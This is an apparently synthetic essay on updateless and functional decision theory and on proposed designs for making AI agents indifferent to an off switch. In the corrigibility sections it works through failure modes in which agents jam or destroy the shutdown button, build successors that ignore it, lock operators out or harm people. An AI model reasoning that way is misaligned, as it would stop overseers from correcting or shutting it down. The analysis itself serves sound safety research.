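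*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 forum post, lists such "intrinsic preferences about counterfactual worlds" as one route to updateless behaviour, but adds that this route is not available to orthodox CDT agents. A causal agent may care just as much about the heads world, but her act doesn't influence what Omega would have predicted, so paying costs her $100 and improves nothing in either world. In this case, counterfactual values make a difference only when combined with a suitable choice rule.

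Under both explanations, the agent should pay when the coin is fair. Suppose instead that the chance of heads was 0.001, with the same sums at stake. The policy of paying is then worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, so the updateless agent refuses. The agent who gives full weight to the counterfactual money still values paying at $9,900, because her calculation starts after the coin has landed and doesn't include the probability of heads.

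To see when the two agree, let p be the chance of heads. The value of the paying policy can be rewritten as:

p × $10,000 − (1 − p) × $100 = (1 − p) × [−$100 + (p / (1 − p)) × $10,000]

The expression in square brackets is the second agent's value for paying, with w equal to p / (1 − p), the odds of heads to tails. Other weights may give the same answer for particular sums, but only this one does so for all sums. A fair coin has odds of 1, so full weight happens to be right in Nesov's case. If the chance of heads is 0.001, the weight must fall to about 0.001. An agent who matches the updateless one on every coin must therefore keep the old odds in her utility function after she learns how the coin landed. This raises the question of whether those odds are still values or are actually credences.

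This explanation does not use a causal decision node because its hypothetical concerns the coin. The utility function sets the coin to heads and leaves the agent's rule unchanged. Omega consults her rule to work out what she would do if asked, and nobody replaces her act.

Suppose Nina is updateless and her baseline is refusing. On tails, paying leaves her $100 worse off than refusing would have. On heads, Omega asks for nothing, and intervening on her act would not change its forecast or the $10,000, so her difference utility is 0. The policy of paying is therefore worth −$50 to her, so she refuses, even though she chooses policies and knows that paying would make her richer on average.

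| Agent | Advantage of paying, fair coin | Advantage of paying, 0.001 chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act, values actual money | −$100 | −$100 |
| Chooses a policy, values actual money | +$4,950 | −$89.90 |
| Evidential, chooses an act, gives heads full weight | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Chooses a policy, difference utility with refusing as baseline | −$50 | −$99.90 |

### Where else the two explanations part

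The explanations also differ in which other situations count. One commenter on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent's prior gives probability q to meeting No-mega and 1 − q to meeting Omega with its fair coin. A policy of paying is worth (1 − q) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth q × $10,000, so she should pay only if q is below about 33%. An agent choosing a policy must therefore consider No-mega even while talking to Omega. An agent who values only what would have happened on heads can ignore No-mega, because a different coin toss would not have led her to meet it.

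Omega could also replace the coin flip with a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent who still judges policies by what she believed before she learned the digit can decide to pay. But there is no possible world in which the digit is different, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls it nonsensical to have intrinsic preferences about what happens in impossible worlds.

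The same post describes a more modest reason for paying. An agent who expects games of this kind can commit now to acting as she would have wanted to commit. This needs no special values, but it doesn't help an agent "born into" the game, who never had a chance to commit. Which games the commitment covers also depends on the agent's original choice rule. If Omega made its forecast before she committed, a causal agent's commitment will not cover that game, because it could not have influenced the forecast, but an evidential agent's may, because committing is evidence about what Omega had already predicted.

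Critics think policies are the wrong thing to evaluate once the agent knows her situation. In Schwarz's example, an agent can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Under FDT, she should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane because the agent is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

S. A. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of CDT that has this feature. Barnett argues that a theory must refuse to condition on certain observations if it is to account properly for predictors and simulations, and that this refusal becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. That is a good reason to want such a policy beforehand. But Schwarz's objection concerns an agent who cares only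 about her actual situation, and Barnett's argument does not show that she has a reason to carry the policy out. An agent who also cares about the situations she might have been in does have a reason to carry it out.

### Did the first updateless theory start from counterfactual values?

Wei Dai's original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), gives the agent concerns of that kind. It appeared on LessWrong five months after Nesov's puzzle. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, it did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

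Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output. The world is a program that calls S at various points. S may not know which program is the real one, so its designers give it a list of programs, P1, P2 and so on, and a utility function over vectors ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. Each E is an execution history, a complete record of how one of the programs runs. For each output it could return, S estimates the probability of each vector, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility.

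Nesov's game becomes a program that takes the result of the toss as its input. When the coin lands tails, the program calls S and subtracts $100 if S agrees to pay. When it lands heads, the program calls Omega's predictor, which examines S, and adds $10,000 if it predicts that S would pay on tails. The agent's utility is half its balance after the tails run plus half its balance after the heads run. Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't change either weight, so the agent never stops counting the heads run.

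(In this version, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, calls it UDT1 and distinguishes it from Dai's improved UDT1.1, in which the agent picks the whole mapping from inputs to outputs.)

Probabilities enter Dai's theory as a special case. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, the utility function can be split up:

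U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = pr(P1) × u1(E1) + pr(P2) × u2(E2) + …

The weights pr(P1), pr(P2) and so on then look like ordinary credences about which program is real. In general, such a split need not exist. The agent could value one history more because of what happens in another, as with the coin toss for the kidney. Requiring the split is much like requiring separability.

In one sense, Dai makes counterfactual values the basic case. The agent has preferences over histories that it may later learn are not real, and the familiar agent who weighs outcomes by probability is a special case of Dai's agent. But the vectors only list how several programs run, without marking one run as actual or describing the others as what would have happened instead. They also include only what follows from the outputs that S really gives, so if Tom dives, they leave out the history in which he stays ashore and everything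 else about the morning is the same.

A designer could add counterfactuals about the agent's own acts to Dai's framework. The utility function could take the program for that morning, replace the output of one call to S with "stay", and run the rest. This is a causal decision node written in code, and it raises the same issue as Nina's two baselines. Replacing the output of a single call leaves any predictor's copy of S untouched, whereas replacing S throughout the program also changes the forecasts. The framework has counterfactuals about coins built in, but the designer would have to supply either kind of replacement.

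What such an agent cares about is open to interpretation. *UDT agents as deontologists*, a LessWrong post from 2010, considers three accounts of an agent who pays Omega. She may regard all the possible worlds as equally real. She may know that only one of them is actual and still value what happens in the others. Or she may care only about the actual world, and only about whether her act there maximises a fixed function that her designers gave her. She would then be like a strict rule-follower, who cares about doing the right thing and not about the results.

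The post favours the last account, but only for agents whose utility function splits up as just described. Commenters objected that any agent could be described as caring only about following its own algorithm, so the account explains nothing specific to UDT. This is a good objection. The three accounts imply the same payments, so we cannot infer from her choices that she values the heads world.

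### Does a policy-chooser need causes at all?

FDT uses interventions on logical facts, which have no settled definition. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. One could estimate the effect of an ordinary act by assigning acts at random to similar agents, but no known experiment shows how the world would have been if an algorithm had a different output everywhere. *Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 forum post, tries to define these interventions.

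The post's main example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. Rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs 1. An FDT agent considers the logical fact "my algorithm pays". If she sets it to "yes", the driver rescues her and she ends up with 999, but if she sets it to "no", he leaves her in the desert and she gets 0. So she pays, even when she is already in town.

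With the ordinary do-operator, everything downstream of the action lies in the future, so the agent has never observed any of it. In a logical graph, however, "I am in town" is downstream of "my algorithm pays", and the hitchhiker has observed it. If she holds on to that observation, paying just loses her 1. A logical do-operator that recommends paying therefore has to make her forget whatever is downstream before she conditions on her choice. Whether it should also cut the incoming arrows, as the ordinary one does, is a separate question, which leaves four options:

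| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Option 1: refuses | Option 2: pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Option 3 (plain EDT): refuses | Option 4: pays |

The verdicts apply to a hitchhiker who has made no commitment. According to the post, it is unclear whether option 2 or option 4 is better. They differ in a case where someone finds a proof that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both, even though burning the money wouldn't affect whether she dies. She burns it under option 4, because doing so is evidence that she will live, but not under option 2.

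Forgetting what is downstream of her algorithm would not make an agent pay in Nesov's game, because the coin is not downstream of it. An agent following the post's version of FDT pays because a further rule forbids her to update on any observations. When the coin is a digit of π, she pays only if she also sets aside what she knows about mathematics, which the post treats as a separate commitment.

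Drawing the logical graph is harder still. The post suggests defining the graph's arrows by the pattern of dependence among logical facts, as statisticians infer causal graphs from data. But an agent who already knows the facts assigns them probabilities near 0 or 1, which show no pattern. She would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance, or count two facts as dependent when their shortest proofs share structure. The post's best procedure still begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent then checks and revises.

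Physical CDT avoids these difficulties, but the post rejects it partly because of cases like this one. Someone runs three identical simulations of a deterministic agent, and each copy can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. A copy that expects the others not to press sees no reason to press, since its press alone would not be enough. An agent who chooses for all three copies has them all press and gains $997. Nina, with not pressing as her baseline, would again decline even as an updateless agent. If all three copies press, the other two would have been enough without her, so each copy's own press has a difference utility of −$1.

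The remaining alternative is a thoroughly updateless evidential agent. She conditions on having a policy, using beliefs that her observations haven't changed, and never intervenes on anything. The post expresses great uncertainty about whether there is any reason to prefer logical causation to this. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers think may not be well defined, such as the smoking case. Dai, commenting on the 2023 post about motivations, says he declined to co-author the FDT paper because its logical counterfactuals may be unnecessary.

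*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (SMK, 2022) argues that reasoning by logical causation can do harm by leading agents to defect. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will usually do so in slightly different ways, so their choices are outputs of different algorithms. Intervening on one does not change the other, so agents who reason by logical causation defect. Evidential agents can still cooperate if their approximations are similar enough, since each one's choice is evidence about the other's. A commenter replied that the nodes in FDT's graphs are practical modelling devices, and that a modeller need not give two similar algorithms separate nodes. That may rescue cooperation, but it makes the modeller's judgement part of the theory.

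If the evidential version is adequate, an agent can choose policies without a causal model of her own choice. Tom would then need a causal model only to define what he wants.

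## What happened when the idea was used to make agents indifferent to an off switch?

Tom and Nina happen to care about what would have happened, but the designers of an artificial agent can choose what it cares about. Since 2010, several researchers have tried to use counterfactual preferences to build an agent that people can switch off.

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it will achieve less once it is off. If its designers reward it for shutting down, it may instead have a reason to get itself shut down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley defines the problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

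Most of the proposed designs rely on what would happen if the button were in a different position. They set the button's position rather than the agent's own act, so, like the preferences about Omega's coin, they don't strictly use a causal decision node. The do-operator that sets the button can appear in the agent's utility function, in the beliefs it plans with, or in its choice rule, and where it appears affects how the design fails.

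### Paying the agent for what it loses

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study the idea in a small model. The agent acts, a shutdown button is either pressed or not, and the agent acts again. U_N is the utility the agent should normally pursue, and U_S is one that favours shutting down. The simplest combination uses U_N if the button is not pressed and U_S if it is.

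Suppose a machine will make 10 paperclips, worth 1 each, if the button stays up, and that U_S gives it 1 for shutting down. If there is a 50% chance of a press, its expected utility is 5.5. If it can jam the button by giving up one paperclip, it gets 9 for certain, so it jams the button. If U_S gave it 100 for shutting down, it would try to get the button pressed. The designers could set the reward at exactly 10, but the right reward changes whenever the machine's prospects change, for example if it wins a lottery.

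Soares and colleagues therefore examine a payment that adjusts itself:

U = U_N, if the button is up

U = U_S + E[U_N given up] − E[U_S given down], if the button is down

When the button is down, the agent receives the utility it would have expected with the button up, and loses what it expected to get from shutting down. Both expectations depend on its first action. Each first action is then worth the expected value of U_N given that the button is up, whether or not the button is pressed, so the agent won't sacrifice even a hundredth of a paperclip to change the chance of a press.

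This formula conditions on the button's position instead of using a do-operator, so it can favor an action for the good news it brings rather than for its effects, as critics say EDT does. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent can build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula values building the arm at 10. The agent therefore builds it, as if committing to press the button on tails could make the coin land heads.

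An agent that can't reach its own button might do something worse and commit to destructive behaviour after any bad luck, so that people shut it down in those cases. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a similar failure in an agent that treats the chance of a press as fixed at 25% but still conditions on the button. If an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, this agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as if the chance of a hit had fallen to 25%.

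The formula also gives the agent no reason to keep the button working in anything it builds. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the code that halts the machinery raises U_N by 1 but lowers U_S by 50 if the button is pressed. The agent leaves the code out, because when U_S falls by 50, the amount that the formula subtracts also falls by 50. This offsets the whole loss, and the agent keeps the gain of 1. Arbital draws the lesson "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt point out that the agent also need not protect equipment that matters only during a shutdown, or make sure that it receives the correct instruction.

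### Adding what would have happened with the button in the other position

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news. In online discussion of the paper, Soares and several readers arrived at a formula of this kind:

U = U_N + E[U_S given do(down)], if the button is up

U = U_S + E[U_N given do(up)], if the button is down

The agent now values what happens plus what would have happened with the button in the other position. If nobody presses the button and it makes its paperclips, it also gets credit for how well it would have shut down if someone had pressed it. The do-operator is in the utility function, and the agent can have accurate beliefs about everything, including the button.

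Whether this formula stops the agent from building the arm depends on what the hypothetical holds fixed. Let s be the value of shutting down properly. If the agent only watches the coin, it gets 10 + s on heads and s on tails, averaging 5 + s. With the arm, it still gets 10 + s on heads. On tails the arm presses the button, and the agent gets s plus whatever it would have got with the button up. If the coin stays at tails in the hypothetical, that second term is 0, so the arm is also worth 5 + s and the agent gains nothing by building it.

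But one version in the discussion computes the hypothetical from the agent's beliefs before it observed anything. On tails the agent then gets s + 5, the arm is worth 7.5 + s, and the agent builds it after all. The utility function therefore needs both the do-operator and the abduction step of Pearl's method, which carries over what the agent has learned about the coin.

The new formula handles the heavy machinery better. It adds U_S in both lines, so leaving out the code gains 1 and loses 50. But this protection depends on the relative size of the two utilities. If the agent could gain 100 units of U_N by building machines that ignore the button, it would build them. One reader imagined an AI that thinks it must take over the world to save it, and decides that making its army of subagents obedient isn't worth the added risk of failure.

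A stranger can also exploit the agent's interest in the hypothetical. Suppose that the button is certain to go down, and the stranger asks for 1 unit of U_N now in return for 2 units if the button stays up. The agent knows that it will lose 1 unit, but it accepts because, when the button is down, its utility function counts the net gain of 1 it would have made if the button had stayed up. It would refuse if the 2 units depended on whether the operators reached for the button, because changing the button's position in the hypothetical doesn't change whether they reached for it. The repair suggested in the discussion was to have the agent act as if nobody else could observe the button's position, but that would replace the odd preference with a false belief.

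Interest in this approach revived in 2025. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, Raemon (2025) recalls that MIRI, the research institute where Soares worked, made a concerted attempt to solve the problem. A commenter on the post had reinvented Armstrong's idea, along with a known fix for managing the news, and thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching an agent between two utility functions. That seems right only if nobody offers the agent deals that depend on the button and the designers have scaled U_N and U_S correctly.

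Koen Holtman had already published a design with its own correction terms in 2019. John Wentworth argued that its agent would still prefer successors that ignore the button, and a defender of the design replied that the agent would be indifferent. Their test case was a choice between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars if the button goes down. U_N counts petrol cars. If the agent's compensation comes from a hypothetical in which the button is up, both machines make the same cars, so the agent is indifferent. If the button stays down in the hypothetical and the agent just keeps its old goal, the machine that ignores the button makes more petrol cars, so the agent prefers it. The compensation gives the agent no reason to choose the machine that obeys on either reading.

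### Ignoring effects that pass through the button

An agent could also have an ordinary utility function and simply disregard one way in which its actions matter. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalises this idea, which came from Chris Olah. Let A be the agent's action, B the position of the button and C the outcome. The agent chooses a probability distribution d over actions, and compares it with each alternative distribution d′ by this standard:

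v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A is drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B given do(A)), and C from P(C given do(A′), do(B))

Here the do-operator is in the choice rule. When the rule scores an alternative, the button's state depends on what the agent actually does, and the rest of the outcome depends on the alternative, with the button held fixed. A distribution d is optimal if no alternative scores higher than d itself. The agent's choice must therefore be the best one given the chance of a press that it produces, much as Paul's credence about pressing had to be stable under deliberation.

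*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* compares this with a simpler method, which uses a probability of the button being pressed that doesn't depend on the agent's action. Because whether the button is pressed does depend on the action, the designer has to assume something about how the agent will act to calculate that probability. Taylor's rule requires this assumption to match the agent's choice.

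Taylor illustrates the rule with a game that has four actions:

| Action | Position of the button | Utility if the button is up | Utility if the button is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | down, because people press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | up | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent shuts down at once, the button stays up, and in that case making 10 paperclips would have been better. If it makes 10 paperclips, the button goes down, and in that case shutting down at once would have been better. The other two actions fail in the same way.

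The only solution is for the agent to shut down at once with 50% probability and make 10 paperclips with 50% probability. The chance that the button is pressed is then 50%, so by Taylor's rule each of these actions is worth 5. Destroying the button is worth 4.5, and pressing it is worth 2.5.

But the agent never gets the 5. Whenever it shuts down at once, the button is up, and whenever it makes paperclips, the button is down, so it scores 0 either way. It would actually have scored 5 if it had pressed the button and shut down.

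In a longer version of the game, the agent has ten steps. On each step it can make a paperclip, press or destroy the button, or shut down for good. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and otherwise the number of steps it spends switched off. Taylor proposed an even chance of stopping after seven paperclips or after eight, which is worth 5 under the rule. A commenter noticed that, with a 50% chance of a press, the agent could do better by making eight paperclips and then checking the button. It would make two more if the button had not been pressed and shut down otherwise, for a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.

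In a corrected solution in the comments, the chance of a press, p, is 5/9, and the arithmetic is correct. Shutting down at once is worth 10p. Making paperclips until the button is pressed is worth 10(1 − p) + 2p, or 10 − 8p. The two are equal when p is 5/9, and each is then worth about 5.6, more than stopping at any point in between. If p were lower, the agent would always keep going, which would make a press certain, and if p were higher, it would always shut down at once, so nobody would press. The agent therefore keeps going with probability 5/9 and shuts down at once with probability 4/9.

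The agent's real expected utility is 5/9 × 2, or about 1.1. It could have gotten 7 by making seven paperclips and stopping, without giving anyone a reason to press the button.

The rule also makes the agent ignore evidence that a press is coming. In another commenter's example, the agent sees a fair coin land and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then the button goes down if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 2 if the button is down, a staple is worth 1 if it is up, and the other combinations are worth nothing. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails is worth 1.5 on average. But Taylor's rule draws the button's position independently of the coin, so the agent treats up and down as equally likely even after seeing how the coin landed. It therefore values a paperclip at 1 and a staple at 0.5, makes a paperclip every time, and averages only 1.

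Someone replied that this is what the designer asked for, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button. The commenter answered that designers might also want an agent to start winding down safely when it sees its operators getting worried, while still not trying to influence whether they press. The rule prevents the agent from responding to signs of worry.

### Two subagents that take the button for granted

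*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) divides the agent into two subagents, here called the worker and the stopper. The worker maximises E[U_N given do(up)] and the stopper maximises E[U_S given do(down)]. Both also take account of what they observe. Either can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

The worker and the stopper both have ordinary utility functions. The do-operator is in their beliefs, so the worker plans as if the button will stay up whatever anyone does, and the stopper plans as if it will go down.

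Wentworth and Lorell expect the subagents to strike a bargain. The worker will hand over all its influence if the button goes down, because it is sure this won't happen, and the stopper will make the opposite promise. Until then, each vetoes any action it considers worse than the default. The worker therefore can't build a successor that ignores the button if this would go badly by the stopper's standards. They also expect, with less confidence, that neither subagent will try to influence the button.

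One commenter challenged that last claim with a paperclip lottery. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. In the first the button goes down, in the second it stays up, and both have a utility of 0 for each subagent. In the third the agent wins the lottery and gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the worker and −6 to the stopper. If the subagents conditioned on the button, both would want the agent to leave it up after a win, because the worker would then expect 3 instead of 0 and the stopper 0 instead of −3. But with the do-operator, the worker expects 2 and the stopper −2 whatever the agent does with the button. The commenter conceded having used ordinary conditioning in the calculation.

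Other objections are harder to answer. Both subagents believe that the button's position doesn't depend on what the operator's hand does. If there is a 50% chance that the operator will reach for the button, the worker thinks there is a 50% chance that he will reach for it and it will stay up, while the stopper thinks there is a 50% chance that he won't reach for it and it will go down. An outsider could offer them a bet that pays them $3 if the hand and the button don't match and loses them $1 if they do. Both subagents value this bet at 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1, so if they care about money they take it, and they lose every time because the hand and the button always match.

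The paper's first idea for a repair is to add another subagent that uses the unaltered model, doesn't care what the agent does, and only tries to profit from the others' bets. This should bring the agent's odds back into line with the evidence. The paper gives no argument about whether this change would also give the agent a reason to influence the button again.

A related objection is that both subagents have to be badly mistaken about the chance of shutdown at every step, which may distort their other beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell agree, and add that any causal agent acts as if it believed a model altered by the do-operator. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a causal agent goes on to perform the act it has cut off from its causes, so the altered model is still a fair guide to the act's effects. The worker and the stopper cut off an event that other people control, and at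 least one of them will be wrong about whether it happens.

(Some ordinary learning agents have a similar blind spot without anyone designing it. Arbital describes work by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau on Q-learning, a method that values each situation by the best situation the agent could reach next. Because the method assumes that the agent will always take the best action, an interruption doesn't teach it to avoid the situation in which it was interrupted. Arbital doubts that this would carry over to an agent that understood what an off switch was.)

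Another commenter asked whether the stopper would block every long-term investment. Suppose investing lowers utility by 1 now and raises it by 10 at each later step. The stopper is sure that shutdown will come at the next step, so it counts only the loss. Wentworth and Lorell reply that these are the worker's utilities, and that the stopper may not care about them at all. This answers the example, but it makes the proposal depend heavily on how the stopper's utility function is designed. If doing nothing is the default and also suits the stopper perfectly, the stopper will veto everything else. Wentworth and Lorell list this as an unsolved problem.

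They also accept that the stopper would not object to removing the button, since it believes the button will be pressed anyway. The design relies on the worker not bothering to remove a button it thinks will stay unpressed. Nothing in the design motivates the agent to keep the operators alive.

### Setting what people try to do

The hypothetical in *Stop button* concerns people's attempts to press the button. Let B be 1 if the button goes down and the AI stops, and 0 otherwise, and let V be whatever utility the designers had in mind before they thought about safety. The proposed utility is:

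U = (B if someone tries to press the button) + (V if nobody tries)

To compute its utility, the AI needs a causal model with a variable for whether people try to press the button. It sets that variable both ways, so the utility function contains the do-operator. The AI gains nothing by frightening people into pressing the button or charming them out of it, because both terms of the utility function fix what people try to do. It also has no reason to press the button itself when nobody wants it pressed, since that would lower V.

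This utility function gives strange results if the AI chooses one act at a time. Suppose that carrying on is worth 100 in V, and that an operator is reaching for the button. Across the two hypotheticals, stopping scores 1 + 0 = 1 and carrying on scores 0 + 100 = 100, so the AI carries on. But the policy "stop if someone tries to press, and otherwise carry on" scores 1 + 100 = 101. A commenter worried that the AI would assume nobody had pressed the button even after someone had. The post's author replied that causal decision theory would apply to the policy, not the act. An AI that chose its policy this way would treat an attempt to press the button as a sign that it should stop.

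The policy still depends on the size of V. If false alarms occur more than 1% of the time, stopping on an alarm loses more than 1 unit of V, and the AI does better by ignoring all alarms. The author agreed that the designers would have to balance the utilities against the losses from the two kinds of error.

A critic imagined an AI that starts building something to kill everyone. People want to press the off switch, but the AI locks them out. It reasons that they want to press it because of what the AI has done, whereas its utility function is about people whose wish comes from an outside intervention. The author replied that the AI would learn its policy in simulated runs. In half of these, an intervention would make people want to press the switch after the AI had been acting for a while, so locking them out would lower its score. This works as long as the AI can't tell an intervention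 from an ordinary change of mind. If it could, it might learn to let people press the switch only when an intervention had made them want to.

The author also lists some faults in the proposal. The AI would build an elaborate system to monitor people for any wish to press the button, to be sure of stopping in time. It might keep people alive in terrible conditions, because dead people can't try to press it. It also has no reason to connect the button to any machines it has set to work, so these might keep running after it stops.

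### Holding opinions fixed

The same method can be applied to influences other than the button. An algorithm that chooses a website's posts to maximise clicks may get more clicks by changing readers' opinions. Carey, Everitt and colleagues proposed that the algorithm should instead maximise the clicks readers would have made if their opinions had stayed the same. This utility function uses the readers' opinions from before they saw the posts, as in the hypothetical half of a twin network.

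Holtman gave an example in which this works. A site offers a reader five links in a row, and she leaves the first time she declines to click. She clicks on a cat post with probability 50%. She clicks on her first panda post with probability 40%, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later panda post. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so a site that maximises clicks shows pandas. The counterfactual site instead counts the clicks she would have made if her opinion of pandas had stayed the same. She would then have clicked on each panda post with probability 40%, for an average of about 0.66 clicks, so this site shows cats.

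Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, in their post on counterfactual control incentives, objected that the result depends on what else can vary. Suppose reading about pandas also teaches people the names of the pandas at the local zoo, and almost everyone who knows the names is fond of pandas. An algorithm that holds fondness fixed but lets knowledge change has little evidence about readers who know the names but aren't fond of pandas. It may attribute the extra clicks to knowledge, show pandas, and change people's opinions as before.

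Everitt and his co-author replied that their method was only meant to remove the agent's reason for controlling opinions, which could still change as a side effect. They changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the danger was greater, because when two variables carry information about each other, an agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the one it is supposed to ignore.

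### Rewarding the agent for giving people power

Max Harms used counterfactuals to try to define an agent whose only goal is to be correctable. It would maximise a measure of the power it gives to the person it serves. In a simplified form, the measure is:

power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are independent draws from the values a person might have, and f(v′, v) is what the agent brings about when the person's real values are v′ but she acts as someone with values v would. The measure is large when acting on v serves v much better than acting on unrelated values does. Harms expected the measure to produce an obedient agent.

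In 2025 he explained why it doesn't. Suppose a waiter maximises this measure. There are ten dishes, each equally likely to be the customer's favourite. Her favourite is worth 1, any other dish 0, and poison −1. If the waiter always brings what she orders, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.1, so her power is 0.9. If it instead poisons anyone who orders her own favourite and brings everyone else what they order, the first term drops to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the second drops to −1, so the measure rises to 1.8. The waiter therefore poisons all real customers, because they order what they like.

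Arbital had warned about this negative sign. An agent that values the gap between an outcome and some standard of comparison has a reason to make the standard worse if it can. Nina was safe from this only because her choices gave her no way to make her own baseline worse. Harms considered dropping the second term, but worried that the agent would then gather power for typical human purposes whenever its instructions were unclear. He recommended discarding the measure, and noted that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have seen the problem.

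### Strange values or a false model

Some of these failures come from the agent's counterfactual preferences, and acting on an accurate model would not remove them. The agent that pays a stranger for a reward it would have received only with the button up already knows it will lose a unit, but it cares about the hypothetical in which it gains one. The waiter also knows that the customers will die. The designer can fix these failures only by changing what the agent values.

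The worker and the stopper lose their bets because they plan with a model in which the operator's hand doesn't move the button. The proposed repair reintroduces the accurate model. Taylor's agent has a similar fault, even though its utility function is ordinary and it may predict its own behaviour correctly. It scores each action using button positions that the action would never produce, so it expects 5 and gets 0.

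The arm that presses the button on tails belongs to neither group. Conditioning causes that failure. Using the do-operator instead removes it, provided the hypothetical also holds the coin's actual result fixed.

| Design | Where is the do-operator? | What does it set? | Main source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference by conditioning | nowhere | nothing | managing the news; a subtracted utility |
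| Utility indifference with do() | utility function | the button | counterfactual preference |
| Taylor's rule | choice rule | the action and the button | false model |
| Worker and stopper | beliefs | the button | false model |
| "Stop button" proposal | utility function, and a causal choice of policy | whether people try to press; the policy | counterfactual preference |
| Clicks with opinions held fixed | utility function | the reader's opinions | counterfactual preference, if other variables carry the same influence |
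| Harms's measure of power | utility function | the values a person acts on | counterfactual preference, with a subtracted utility |

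## Which counterfactual is meant, and can the agent know it?

Whether some of the shutdown designs worked depended on what their hypotheticals held fixed, and Tom's and Nina's preferences raise the same issue. To say what would have happened, we have to choose an action for comparison and decide what else stays the same. Even then, the agent may be unable to find out the answer.

Work on harm deals with both problems in detail.

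### Harm compared with a baseline

Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover without treatment and the other half die. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A risky drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Half of the patients not cured by the mild drug recover anyway, so both drugs have a survival rate of 80%. Richens and colleagues, who devised the example, think doctors would favour the mild drug because it never kills anyone.

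In 2022 they proposed a definition of harm that separates the two drugs. If an agent does a and the outcome is y, then:

harm = sum over y* of P(baseline would have led to y*, given a and y) × max(0, u(y*) − u(y))

Here u measures how well off the affected person is, and the "max" leaves out cases where the baseline would have been no better for her. Swapping the two utilities gives the definition of benefit. The probability comes from Pearl's three steps.

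With no treatment as the baseline and a utility of 1 for survival, the mild drug has an expected harm of 0 and the risky drug has one of 0.1. The risky drug kills 20% of patients, but in the model the allergy is independent of the ability to recover unaided, so half of those patients would have died anyway.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's advantage over the baseline in expected utility always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This difference is 0.3 for both the mild drug (0.3 − 0) and the risky drug (0.4 − 0.1), so an agent who cares only about survival is indifferent between them. A harm-averse agent subtracts a further λ times the harm, where λ is positive, and so prefers the mild drug. The harm-averse agent's utility is counterfactual but has a fixed baseline, so it can't produce cycles like Vera's.

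Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In another of their examples, an investor expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however large the penalty. It changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because it doesn't distinguish market losses from losses it causes. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies the stake by 20.

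Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published curve relating the daily dose to the improvement in patients' symptoms, which other researchers had fitted to pooled data from randomised trials. They treated the curve as a structural causal model, with a zero dose as the baseline. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ set to 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. By lowering the dose further, a doctor could cut the expected harm by 90% and lose only 2% of the improvement.

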